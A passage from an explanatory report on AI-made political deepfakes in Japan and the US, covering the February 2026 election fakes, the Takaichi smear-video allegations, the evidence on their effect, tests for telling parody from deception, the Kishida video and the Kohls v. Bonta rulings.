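| On TikTok | 43,122 |
| On YouTube | 232 |
| On X | 129 |

Both breakdowns add up to 43,483. The organization says that some posts may be counted more than once, so the number of separate items could be lower. It also says that voices are particularly hard to match and that the real total is probably much larger. A lawsuit supports the point about voices. According to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026), the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in November 2025 over at least 188 videos with narration that he says imitates his voice. That is more than half the organization's total for all voices, although the two counts may not cover the same months.

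TikTok's share is more than 99 percent, which is so high that it may partly reflect how the organization searched. The posts drew about 335 million views, or around 7,700 each. The organization estimates that celebrities and other rights holders lost between ¥2 billion and ¥4.5 billion, based on fees for using a likeness or voice and on the advertising value of the views. That is ¥6 to ¥13 a view, hundreds of times what a TikTok maker would earn on the assumptions in the previous section. The estimate measures what permission and publicity would have cost, so it is a poor guide to makers' profits.

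The study covered entertainers, not politicians, though the technique is the same for a party leader's face. Many of the posts turned anime into live action or made characters sing in an anime character's voice. The Justice Ministry's August 2026 guidance on unauthorised likenesses and voices also includes singing among its examples of misuse. The count shows how many such posts people in Japan were encountering in the summer of the upper house election, before Sora 2 or any of the 2026 tools existed.

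### Convincing people and reaching them

A technically good video may not convince anyone. USAGM reports that few commenters on the videos of American leaders singing in Chinese thought the videos were real, though comments are a rough guide, since people who are fooled may not comment. But The Star describes YouTube users mistaking the musical tributes to Charlie Kirk, the American activist assassinated in September 2025, for real songs by stars such as Ed Sheeran and Justin Bieber. Both sets of videos used singing and imitated voices, so the difference is probably mostly due to how likely the event was, since a pop star might well record a tribute. AI tools have not made it easier to come up with a plausible event.

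Finding an audience is harder still. Videos on the automated YouTube channels that DFRLab traced each drew between a few hundred and several million views.

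## What part did AI-made videos play in the February 2026 election?

Press reports describe three AI-made fakes from the lower house campaign, which ran from 27 January to 7 February 2026. Two drew well over a million views each. A separate dispute began in late April, when a magazine alleged that people around Prime Minister Takaichi had secretly produced videos attacking her rivals. She and her secretary deny the allegation. No known study shows that any of these videos changed how people voted.

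### Three fakes from the campaign

The best-known AI-made video of the election is an altered campaign broadcast. Japanese parties get airtime during elections for policy statements, which tend to be stiff. The Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party that politicians from the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had founded in January, recorded one with its co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito. In the altered version, the two men suddenly push over their desk, pick up fans and dance.

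According to J-CAST News, the video spread on X at the end of January, with more than a million views in one day. The count had passed 1.6 million by 2 February. The maker is unidentified, and it is unclear whether the party complained or anyone took the video down. The view count does not separate viewers who saw the video as parody from those who saw it as an insult.

On 28 January, the day after the official campaign began, someone posted a video on X of invented street interviews with elderly women who do not exist. The women say that a speech by "Sanae-chan", an affectionate form of Takaichi's first name, stirred their hearts and that they must clear the way for her. The video had 1.84 million views and more than 20,000 likes as of 4 February, according to J-CAST, which drew on an Asahi Shimbun report.

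The original video carried a notice that AI had made it. By 3 February that version was no longer online, and a copy without the notice was circulating. Nobody has explained who took down the original, or how many of the views each version received. The person who made the video and the person who reposted it without the notice may well have been different people with different aims. If so, the person who reposted it was responsible for the deception.

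Like the AI grandmothers on YouTube, the women are not deepfakes, but the street interview is a news format, and viewers tend to treat it as a small sample of public opinion. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election*, there were fabricated images as well as videos of such interviews, and fact-checking organizations warned the public about them.

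The third fake purports to show two party leaders at the unveiling of a red, communist-style party logo, according to The Decoder. There is no reliable view count for it, and it is unclear who posted it, who objected or whether it is still online. Its setting is more believable than the dancing video's because parties do unveil logos.

Fakes also targeted the governing side. The Yomiuri editorial of 6 February, reproduced on QOSHE, mentions a picture on X of Takaichi with her face unnaturally altered.

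### How common was this material?

Three videos are too few to show how much AI-made material voters saw. The broadest attempt at a count is GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) ("Report on social media in the February 2026 lower house election"). The company, which normally protects firms against impersonation, worked with the AI company NABLAS to collect about 3.52 million posts, pictures and videos, including reposts, from X, TikTok and Facebook. They used 1,391 search terms, such as the names of parties and candidates. Software then checked the pictures and videos for visible marks indicating that AI had made them.

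GMO found no marked increase in AI fakes during the campaign, but it did find that the share of material with a visible AI mark rose by a factor of up to 1.46. However, for each platform, the company picked the two dates between which the share had grown the most, so even a share that fluctuated without any trend would produce a factor above 1.

The method also misses a lot. Platforms often strip out hidden data about a file's origin when they reprocess uploads, so a visible mark is usually the best remaining clue. A copy without its AI notice, like the one of the street interviews, could escape the count. The study left out YouTube, where most of the known Japanese makers and clip channels work. GMO says outsiders can't reliably identify AI fakes with current technology.

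On X and Facebook, posts with AI-made pictures or videos spread more readily than others. AI may not be the cause, because people may use it mostly for jokes and attacks, which spread readily anyway.

The Japan Fact-check Center had a different impression. Its editor, Daisuke Furuta, lists in a slide presentation an explainer on the election whose title refers to a sharp increase in AI-made fake pictures and videos, with the dancing leaders and Takaichi's elderly admirers as examples. The two accounts may be compatible, because GMO looked for a rise within 12 days, while the fact-checkers probably compared the campaign with earlier elections, when such videos were rarer.

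Furuta's figures also suggest that AI was only one part of the problem. The centre published 25 fact-checks and six explainers on the election, and other fact-checkers and large news organizations together published 71 items. The centre's work covered false statements about candidates and parties, unsupported claims of election fraud, and statements by candidates, none of which require AI-made video.

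### The allegations about Takaichi's campaign

*Shukan Bunshun* is a weekly magazine known for its scoops, with a circulation of about 360,000. In late April 2026 it began to report that Takaichi's state-paid first secretary and others had made videos against her rivals and posted them from anonymous accounts. Bernama's *PM Takaichi Denies Online Smearing Campaign Against Opponents By Her Camp* (2026), a Kyodo report, gives examples. Videos from the LDP leadership race of 2025 reportedly called Shinjiro Koizumi, now defence minister, "incapable" and a "puppet of hereditary politics". Material for the February election reportedly called Yukio Edano, a former opposition leader, a "professional complainer". Edano ran for the Centrist Reform Alliance and lost his seat.

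Accounts of the allegation differ on AI. The Kyodo report doesn't mention it, and neither does Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*. But *Dirty tricks* (2026), an article from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ), says that Bunshun accuses the secretary of commissioning hundreds of AI-generated videos from an entrepreneur. The process that Bunshun describes was almost completely automated:

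1. The entrepreneur collected 20 smartphones.
2. He created three Gmail accounts for each phone, which makes 60.
3. He used these to open accounts on X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.
4. Software generated the videos for posting. They ridiculed Koizumi and another leadership candidate, Yoshimasa Hayashi, and lavishly praised Takaichi.

If every Gmail address had opened one account on each platform, the total would have been 240. The description also fits the account of an IT company head, who told the Shimotsuke Shimbun that he had mass-produced videos in the leadership race with his own AI software. The reports that AI was used rest on Bunshun and on a producer's account of his own work. There is no known independent examination of the videos.

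These accounts also do not describe any deepfakes. The quoted insults are opinions, and a video can call a politician incapable without inventing anything he said or did. If the allegation is true, the main deception was about who was behind the videos, because viewers would have mistaken a campaign's attacks for the views of ordinary people.

Takaichi first denied the story in the Diet on 8 May. She said her staff had told her they had shared no negative information or videos about other candidates. Three days later she said she believed her secretary rather than a weekly magazine, and that personal attacks were not her approach. She also said the secretary and the producer did not know each other.

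On 3 June Bunshun released audio that it said came from an online meeting between the two men. Takaichi first said she did not intend to pay for a subscription to hear it. By 5 June she had listened, and she told the Diet it was difficult to judge from the recording whether the speaker was her secretary. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi Faces Challenges from Defamatory Video Scandal* quotes her as saying that the man "spoke briskly in a much higher pitch" than her secretary did with her. She called this strange, but the reported exchanges include no claim that AI had produced the voice. Some observers suggested an independent voice analysis, according to News On Japan, but no result of one is known.

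Takaichi then changed one part of her account. Another weekly, *Shukan Gendai*, had reported on the online meeting, and on 5 June she told the Diet that her secretary said the report was untrue. J-CAST reports that she withdrew that answer on 10 June after asking him again. A senior Constitutional Democrat said that people could hardly be blamed for calling her original answer a false statement to parliament.

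Xinhua's *Japan PM faces backlash after saying smear video questions cut into work* (2026) cites a Kyodo poll from 21 June in which 49.7 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with Takaichi's explanation and 38.9 percent thought it sufficient. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has been eager to report criticism of Takaichi, but the poll is Japanese.

On 22 June Takaichi promised a written statement from the secretary within days. The lower house's budget committee received it on 22 July. According to Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026), the secretary denied making or spreading defamatory videos. He said that he did not clearly remember the producer but admitted that they had met online. He said they had probably discussed the producer's experience with social media and the state of the leadership race, and that he had not asked for any videos.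 He could not confirm that Bunshun's recording came from that meeting.

The secretary's denial about the February lower house election was weaker than his denial about the leadership race. He could not confirm whether he had been in touch with the producer before the election. Bunshun alleges that during the campaign he sent emails ordering smear videos and thanking their producer. According to Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal, criticized for denial* (2026), he replied that he found no such records and did not recall "any such thing".

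The admitted meeting counts against Takaichi's original claim that the two men did not know each other. But it doesn't establish that the secretary ordered any videos, and the producer's word calls for caution. He helped develop "Sanae Token", a cryptocurrency named after Takaichi that Japan's financial regulator was investigating. Someone with a stake in such a token could profit from her popularity and might promote her without being asked. FCCJ reports that some people think he acted on his own initiative, for publicity or to win favour. The secretary says nobody explained the token's issuance to him.

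The July statement is the latest documented development. The Centrist Reform Alliance called for the secretary to answer questions in the Diet, and one of its members asked the budget committee to hold a special session on the matter. There is no known ruling or official finding on who ordered the videos, so the claim about Takaichi's campaign remains disputed.

### Hobbyists, producers and foreign accounts

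The makers of the three fakes from the campaign are unknown and could be either hobbyists or political operatives. FCCJ notes that third parties post most political videos and that the videos' origins are often unclear.

A paid or partisan producer is easier to recognise from many videos than from one. Dozens of accounts posting the same attacks on the same people suggest organisation, even if each video looks like an amateur's. They don't show whether anyone commissioned the videos, which is what the Takaichi dispute is about.

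Spending is unlikely to reveal such a producer. FCCJ cites Japanese media reports that Takaichi's team spent about ¥84 million on promotion in the 2024 LDP leadership race, including about ¥34 million (roughly 40 percent) on video production and social media. These figures give a sense of a campaign's budget but are not evidence of smear videos. By the earlier estimate of ¥1,200 for two minutes of AI video at late-2026 prices, 300 such videos would cost ¥360,000, about one percent of the ¥34 million. They would have cost more in 2025, but a private supporter could still have paid for them.

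Covert campaigning doesn't require AI. According to News On Japan, people associated with one campaign in the 2025 leadership race asked supporters to post favourable comments online while criticising rival candidates, and later apologised.

Foreign networks were also involved. The OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* records about 400 China-linked accounts that used AI-generated images to spread disinformation about Takaichi.

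### Views and votes

The two fakes with known view counts were hits, but they were small compared with the rest of the campaign online.

| Videos | Views |
|---|---|
| Dancing leaders (X) | More than 1.6 million by 2 February |
| Invented street interviews (X) | 1.84 million by 4 February |
| Clip of Takaichi at a handshake event (YouTube) | More than 5.8 million |
| Takaichi's video message for the LDP | More than 100 million by 4 February |
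| All videos of Takaichi, many of them critical | About 450 million |
| All election videos on YouTube | About 2.8 billion |

The last two totals come from go2senkyo.com, a Japanese election website that FCCJ cites. The rows are not strictly comparable because J-CAST's figures for X count how often the post appeared on a screen, a looser measure than how often people played the video. The totals can also count the same person several times, and FCCJ mentions speculation that someone artificially boosts the views of some Takaichi videos. Even if each of the 1.84 million views of the street interviews had come from a different voter, those voters would have made up less than 2 percent of an electorate of just over 100 million.

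To change a vote, a video has to reach an eligible voter who hasn't firmly decided. That person has to take something from it, true or false, and still care about it on polling day. View counts are a poor measure of whether a video reached such voters, and they don't measure its effect on them.

The closest thing to evidence on the later steps is a survey by Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University. Ogasawara questioned 1,800 voters online between election night and 10 February and got 1,793 valid responses. According to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026), 921 respondents had seen or heard at least one of five false claims from the campaign, and about 80 percent of those who had encountered such claims believed them. Another news report on the survey puts the figure at more than 65 percent, perhaps because the share was calculated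 differently.

These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence about AI-made video. About a quarter of respondents had come across the most widely known claim, that foreigners buying flats as investments had caused the rise in condominium prices, and 89.6 percent of that group believed it. Two other claims were that Saito had said some things were more important than people, and that abolishing the Children and Family Agency would pay for tax cuts. About 73 percent believed each. A fourth claim was that genuine footage of an opposition rally was AI-made.

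Respondents also named television (32.7 percent) more often than social media (20.0 percent) as the place where they had seen false information. Ogasawara thinks television news may have helped spread some of it, and that broadcasters and others probably repeated candidates' statements without checking them. A false claim in a politician's speech can therefore reach more people than a well-made fake on X.

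The survey can't show an effect on votes because it began after people had voted and has no earlier answers to compare with. Someone who believed the claim about foreign buyers may have believed it for years and chosen a party accordingly. Researchers could better test for an effect by questioning the same voters before and after they saw a video, or by showing it to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves. No such study of the February videos is known.

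The LDP won by a landslide, and according to the Kyodo report, observers saw Takaichi's skilful use of social media as a strong factor. That includes her own posts and genuine footage as well as anything made with AI, so the result is weak evidence of the effect of AI-made videos. As with Sanseito's videos in 2025, people may also have watched because Takaichi was already popular.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 involved far more AI material, but the evidence of its effect is no clearer. In *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか* (2026) ("Did a flood of AI slop sway the US midterms?"), Furuta cites a count of 289 political advertisements made or altered with AI, costing more than $187 million. Republican candidates and groups paid for over 90 percent of that, and their party lost both houses of Congress. In Maine, a week before the vote, a fake video appeared to show the Democratic Senate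 candidate threatening campaign staff, and the candidate won by more than seven points.

Furuta concludes that AI-made material did not decide the elections. That is probably right, at least for the large Democratic victories, though nobody can tell from the result alone whether a fake cut a winner's margin from, say, eight points to seven. Furuta also warns that damage to trust is much harder to measure.

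## Where does parody end and deception begin?

Parody depends on the audience knowing that it is an imitation, but an online video has several audiences. Subscribers to a comic channel know what to expect, while someone who comes across the same clip in a feed, with a new caption and no idea who made it, may not. Fact-checkers, scholars and courts have a number of tests for telling parody from deception. These give the same result for obvious jokes and obvious frauds, but often give different results for other videos, including the best-known Japanese example, the fake video of Prime Minister Kishida in 2023.

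### What the tests ask

Legislators and courts often start with how an ordinary viewer would perceive a video. A 2024 California election law covered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down. This wording does not separate how real a recording looks from how believable the event is. A flawless video of two presidents singing a duet looks real, but hardly anyone would believe they sang it.

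It is also hard to say who the reasonable viewer is. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories argues in its *Satire Policy* that jokes sometimes need checking because an online audience includes children, drunk people and sensible people who lack the background to get the joke. One of its examples is a foreign journalist who has never heard of The Onion, an American parody newspaper. This is a realistic case for political videos, which cross borders easily.

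Another test is whether the video asserts a fact about the person it shows. The Japan Fact-check Center's *JFC Fact-check Rules* limit the centre's work to claims presented as fact. If someone says that the sky is cloudy, it looks like rain and it would be wise to take an umbrella, the centre would check only whether the sky is cloudy. The *Fact-Checking Guidelines* (2019), which the nonprofit FactCheck Initiative Japan wrote for Japanese newsrooms, also exclude opinions.

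The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as an account of real events, but still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court threw out the award because the joke, though vicious, made no factual claim that a reasonable reader would believe.

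Misinformation researchers also look for names, logos and other marks borrowed from a trusted source. Claire Wardle's list of seven forms of misleading material, reproduced for journalists in Media Helping Media's *Forms of information disorder*, includes "imposter content", which impersonates a genuine source. News Literacy Project's *5 Types of Misinformation* (2024), a poster from an American education nonprofit, defines it as the false use of a well-known name, brand or logo to fool people. This is the easiest test to apply, because a logo is either in the picture or not. Plenty of good parody copies the look of the news, though, so the useful distinction is between borrowing a format, as The Onion does, and borrowing the identity of a real broadcaster.

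Cropping and reposting may also hide the joke. Lead Stories says one reason it checks satire is that some viewers miss the disclaimer and the hints, which is easy to do online. A notice in a video's description is lost when someone downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, and an opening title is lost when someone trims the first five seconds. A joke that is visible in every shot is much harder to remove. Even without editing the video, a reposter may be able to give it what the News Literacy Project calls a "false context" by adding a serious caption.

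The hardest disagreement is over whether to classify content by its intent or its effect. Wardle's list includes satire because it has the "potential to fool", even though she says it has no intention to cause harm, but the News Literacy Project reserves the term "fabricated content" for inventions designed to deceive. FactCheck Initiative Japan recommends the rating "False" when the core of a claim is inaccurate, and "Fake" when there is also strong suspicion that the speaker knows it is. This distinction works well for separating liars from people who have made a mistake, but badly for comedy, because satirists always know that the scene is invented and differ from liars in not wanting people to believe it.

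The Japan Fact-check Center's five published ratings, "true", "almost true", "baseless", "inaccurate" and "false", concern accuracy and evidence, not motive. Neither the centre's English rules nor its *JFC活動報告* (2025) ("JFC activity report") has a category for satire. The centre chooses what to check by how many people a claim affects, how serious the consequences are and how close the matter is to people's lives in Japan. A comic video can therefore qualify for a check if it presents something as fact and spreads widely.

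In practice the Japan Fact-check Center also looks at how viewers react. In June 2026 it examined a video of an armed robbery that posts on X had presented as happening in Japan. A commenter had already identified the place as Kuwait, but the centre said it checked the posts partly because many others believed them. In August it gave a similar reason for examining posts that blamed terrorists for an explosion at a shopping centre in Kumamoto. Neither case involved satire, but if the centre handles jokes in the same way, it will consider a joke worth checking once enough people believe it.

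Lead Stories took much the same approach before it had a policy on satire. Schenk (2019), in *On The Difference Between Fake News and Satire*, recalls that the site looked for false stories that were spreading and explained why they were false, without much concern for how or why they had come about.

It is sensible for fact-checkers to judge a video by its effect on viewers, because a correction helps the people who were fooled and does its maker little harm. The same test would be much harsher in court, because whether makers had to pay damages would depend on how many strangers missed the joke.

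### The Kishida video of 2023

The 25-year-old from Osaka who made the Kishida video produced it in about an hour, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report in the Borneo Bulletin. He took a clip from a news report on one of Kishida's online press conferences. He spoke the vulgar lines himself and used voice-cloning software to turn his voice into the prime minister's. Then he adjusted Kishida's mouth to match the words and added a caption, "Prime Minister Kishida: I definitely did it", in a typeface like the one Nippon Television used.

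The Asia Business Daily mentions the word "LIVE" on the screen, along with the network's logo and the "Breaking News" ticker. It is unclear who cut the nearly four-minute original down to the 30-second clip that drew more than 2.3 million views on X.

An ordinary viewer had reasons both to doubt the clip and to believe it. Prime ministers do not normally make sexual confessions on the news. But people expect breaking news to be surprising, and in 2023 they had seen far fewer convincing fakes than they have now. The Yomiuri quotes comments such as "The ill effects of AI" and "A malicious fake video", so some viewers recognised it as fake. It quotes nobody who believed the clip, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that nobody did.

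The clip asserted a fact about Kishida, at least in form, because the caption reported a confession. Hustler's mock advertisement about Falwell was also a sexual confession in a borrowed format, and it was no kinder to him. But Hustler printed a small-type warning not to take the advertisement seriously, and its readers knew what sort of magazine it was. Press descriptions of the Kishida clip mention no such notice, and people scrolling through X had no comparable clue.

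The use of Nippon Television's logo is the strongest point against the video. The network called this "totally unforgivable" and said it would take action, according to Khaosod English's *Fake video of Japan PM making sexual remarks goes viral* (2023). In the Yomiuri's version of the statement, the network also objected to the use of its footage and promised appropriate measures "if necessary". There is no known record of a lawsuit. The network's complaint was about its own name and material, so it would have been much the same even if Kishida hadn't minded the video.

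Kazutoshi Sasahara, who studied AI-made fakes at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, told the Yomiuri that fakes disguised as news spread because they attract a lot of attention. If he was right, the logo helped the clip spread as well as deceive viewers.

Cutting the video to 30 seconds made it more misleading. Viewers of the original on Niconico had more than seven times as long to notice that something was wrong, and they were on a site with a long tradition of comic remixes. Viewers on X had neither that time nor that setting to help them recognize the joke, but they still saw the logo and caption, which made the clip look like a news broadcast.

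The maker told the Yomiuri that he intended the video as satire and wanted to make people laugh. He also said that everyone knows prime ministers, so videos of them quickly get attention. He could have wanted both laughs and attention without wanting people to believe the confession, so he probably intended the video as parody. Its effect is hard to judge, because the 2.3 million views show its reach but not whether viewers believed it. The video would fit under both satire and imposter content on Wardle's list.

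His joke did not need Nippon Television's real logo. An invented channel with a silly name would have kept the imitation of Kishida intact, given viewers on X a clue that the video was a parody, and left the broadcaster out of it. Defending the video as satire of a prime minister therefore doesn't justify its use of the logo very well.

### The song, the dance and the street interviews

The same tests give different results for the video of Trump and Putin singing about peace than for the altered campaign broadcast and invented street interviews from the February 2026 election.

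| Test | Kishida, 2023 | Trump and Putin song | Dancing party leaders | Street interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would an ordinary viewer think it happened? | Possibly | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Quite possibly |
| Does it assert a fact about a real person? | Yes, in form | No | Hardly | Only indirectly, about support for Takaichi |
| Does it borrow a trusted source's marks? | Yes, a real network's logo | No sign of it | Yes, a real party's broadcast | A news format |
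| Does the joke survive reposting? | Poorly | Yes | Yes, if the dance is left in | No |
| What did the maker intend? | A joke, by his own account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the original had an AI notice |

The song is easy to classify as parody because the singing is the joke, and almost any excerpt still includes it. At worst, a credulous viewer could conclude that two presidents had recorded a duet.

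The video of the dancing leaders passes most of the tests but fails one, because it used a genuine campaign broadcast, which voters have good reason to trust. It seems wrong to condemn it along with the Kishida clip, as a strict rule against borrowed sources would, because a viewer who trusted the broadcast at the start would probably stop doing so when the two men pushed over their desk. Cropping is also less of a problem than it was for the Kishida clip, because a version that ended before the dance would presumably show little more than the original broadcast.

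The street interviews are the hardest case for tests built around real people. The video was probably the most likely of the four to mislead, because nothing in it was absurd. Elderly women do admire Takaichi, and television reporters do ask people about politics in the street. Yet it looks harmless by those tests, because the women did not exist, so no real person was misquoted, and praise for a prime minister is an opinion. The original had an AI notice that a later copy lacked. If someone other than the maker removed it, a test of the maker's intent would clear the maker but would not cover whoever removed the notice.

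The fake unveiling of a party logo features a design that The Decoder describes as red and communist in style. Calling a party communist is an opinion, and a cartoonist could express it by drawing the party's leaders under a red flag. A realistic video of the leaders presenting such a logo expresses the same opinion through an invented event that could easily have happened. Viewers have to work out that the event is made up, which would be obvious in a cartoon.

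### For and against protecting AI parody

Satire of the powerful has a strong claim to protection because its targets can often suppress it. Politicians, for example, write the laws that govern satire about them. They can also answer back more easily than almost anyone else. A prime minister whose campaign message gets more than 100 million views in nine days needs little help responding to a comic video with one million views.

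Defenders of AI parody add that obviously absurd videos don't need labels. Nobody needs a caption to know that two party leaders didn't push over their desk and dance in a solemn policy broadcast. A caption also gives away the punchline and slightly insults the audience. Even a well-meant rule does harm if its limits are vague, and it harms amateurs most, because a television company can ask its lawyers whether a sketch is legal, while someone who has spent an hour on a video at home will probably just delete it.

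*The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), by the American legal group Liberty Justice Center, argues that the remedy for misleading speech is more speech, and that governments should not decide what is true in political debate. This argument is strongest when the falsehood is easy to expose and the government has a stake in what is judged true, as is often the case with jokes about the government.

The first argument against wide protection is that makers cannot control how a clip spreads after they post it. Someone else may shorten it, remove its notice, translate it or show it to people who have never heard of the channel. A cartoon is still visibly a drawing wherever it is shared, and an impressionist on a stage is visibly somebody else. The more realistic an AI-made clip is, the more viewers need a label or setting to recognise it as parody, and the next person to share it can remove either.

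A clip can also be harmless in tone and still attribute invented words to a real person. In March 2026, a viral video appeared to show Takaichi vowing never to set foot in the United States again after Trump made a remark about Pearl Harbor in her presence. *NO EVIDENCE Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi Publicly Said She No Longer* (Malashenko, 2026) found no credible source for the statement and judged that the audio was probably AI-generated. The maker's purpose is unknown. The words were not obscene, and an angry leader might say something like them. They also concerned Japan's most important ally. The statement was not absurd enough to signal to viewers that the video was fake.

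Anyone caught deceiving people with a video can say afterwards that it was a joke, and outsiders usually cannot check. A rule based entirely on the maker's stated intention would therefore be easy to abuse.

The defence of parody is very persuasive for the videos of dancing leaders and weak for those that put plausible remarks in a cloned voice. The reverse is true of the objection about lost context. Deadpan videos, in which a convincing voice says something only slightly too frank to be real, are hard to judge because they are often the sharpest satire and also the easiest to mistake for the truth.

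### Kohls v. Bonta

One such video led to the main American court case on the subject. Christopher Kohls posts comic political videos as "Mr Reagan". In 2024 he had about 360,000 YouTube subscribers and 80,000 followers on X, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an early order in the case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice-president and a presidential candidate. In it, an AI copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that anyone who criticises her is both sexist and racist.

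*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, points out that he had labelled the video as parody. The Associated Press reported that Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it without noting that it had been released as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a member of Harris's party, denounced the video on X. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

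One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who made or shared deceptive election material. It covered realistic fakes of candidates and officials that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was lawful only with a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The other law, AB 2655, applied to large platforms. Its main duties, according to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), included responding to users' reports within 36 hours and removing or labelling material that met the definition.

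Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 provisionally in October 2024 and ruled against it on 29 August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in acting. He cited automated calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, allegedly in Joe Biden's voice, that told people not to vote. But under the US Constitution's First Amendment, a law that restricts political speech because of its content must do so by the least restrictive means available. He found that California had gone much further than it needed to:

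- The law punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but left flattering ones alone, which the judge treated as discrimination between viewpoints.
- Whether a satirical video helps or harms a candidate depends on who watches it. A fake speech in favour of open borders might please a candidate's supporters and repel everyone else.
- In many of the videos the required notice would have filled the whole screen. A compulsory disclaimer, the judge wrote, "would kill the joke".
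- Narrower rules were possible. California could have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

California defended the law by arguing that it didn't cover real parody, because parody doesn't claim to be an authentic record. The judge disagreed. People had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and California itself had earlier said that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. The state's lawyer took no position when the judge asked whether the law covered that video, the most famous example, so it is hard to blame makers for not knowing where the line is.

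For the tests, the most important point in the ruling is that a video can be a sincere parody and still deceive some reasonable people. The judge protected the plaintiffs' videos anyway, but left existing remedies in place, including defamation, privacy and copyright claims. Under this approach, the maker of the Kishida video would have a weaker case than Kohls had with the Harris video, because Nippon Television's complaint about its footage is close to an ordinary copyright claim.

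The weakest part of the ruling is probably its reliance on counterspeech. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter them. The judge gave more weight to the plaintiffs' expert, who cited Community Notes, the system by which users of X add corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot. Experience in Japan partly supports both experts. The Japan Fact-check Center's activity report says that most of its articles spread less on X than the claims they correct, but often rank higher in search results. Such corrections are more useful to someone who looks up a claim a month later than to someone who sees a fake two days before voting.

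Mendez had struck down the platform law, AB 2655, earlier the same month, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He ruled on the separate ground that Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X Corp., Kohls and others filed replies in March.

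Kohls's lawyers still listed the case as open in August 2026, and there is no known decision on the appeal. The arguments in the appeal concern the platform law, so the ruling on makers appears to stand. That ruling's order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and his two fellow plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. Other makers can rely on the ruling's reasoning, but the order doesn't cover them. Kohls has also challenged a similar law in Minnesota.

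A second federal court has since ruled similarly. In September 2026 a judge blocked Montana from enforcing a law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements, according to Charles (2026) in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, published by the conservative site Townhall. Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, reports that Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee (an organisation that raises and spends campaign money) that had been accused of breaking the law. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, finds no consensus among the other states' rules and no federal rules on AI in elections.

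None of these rulings binds Japan, whose constitution and election law are different. But the disagreement over labels matters there too, because in July 2026 the Diet chose to require election material to carry the kind of notice that Mendez thought would ruin a parody.

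## Can viewers tell, and do labels help?

Requiring a notice may be worthwhile even if it spoils the joke, provided that many viewers would otherwise think the video was real and the notice prevents that. The evidence on both points is weaker than the Japanese debate suggests. The most quoted statistic on how easily people are fooled comes from a survey that contained no AI video, and a large experiment that included Japanese participants found that small AI labels hardly changed what people believed.

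### Where the 51.5 percent comes from

During the February 2026 campaign, The Decoder reported that 51.5 percent of survey respondents had believed fake news to be true, and credited the figure to Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan. The Business & Human Rights Centre reports it as 51.5 percent of "people". Both cite the figure in items about AI-made fakes, so a reader could easily conclude that half of Japanese viewers fall for deepfakes.

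The number comes from a study that Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2024) carried out with Google Japan, *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* ("Survey research on false information, fact-checking and education"). They proceeded as follows:

1. Between 1 and 5 February 2024 they surveyed members of an online panel aged 15 to 69. They collected 20,000 valid responses to a short screening survey and 5,000 to the main one.
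2. They showed respondents 15 false claims that had spread in Japan in 2022 and 2023, without saying that the claims were false.
3. Respondents marked the claims they had already seen or heard somewhere. After weighting, 37.0 percent had come across at least one.
4. For each claim they had already met, respondents chose between "I think it is correct", "I don't know" and "I think it is wrong".

Of the answers to the last question, 51.5 percent were "correct" and 14.5 percent were "wrong", which leaves 34 percent for "I don't know". These are shares of encounters with false claims, so someone who had encountered five claims counts five times, and the 63 percent of people who had encountered none are left out.

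The 15 claims were ordinary political and health rumours, and none was an AI-made video. One was that the Kishida government would tax scholarships and unemployment benefits, and another was that food makers could list additives made from crickets simply as "amino acid". The share of "correct" answers ranged from 44.5 percent for claims about wars to 58.9 percent for claims about foreigners and sexual minorities, and age made little difference. In *偽・誤情報問題の現状と有効な対策* ("The state of the false information problem and effective countermeasures"), a presentation to a government panel in November 2024, Yamaguchi said that AI-made fakes were still a limited part of false information but might increase explosively.

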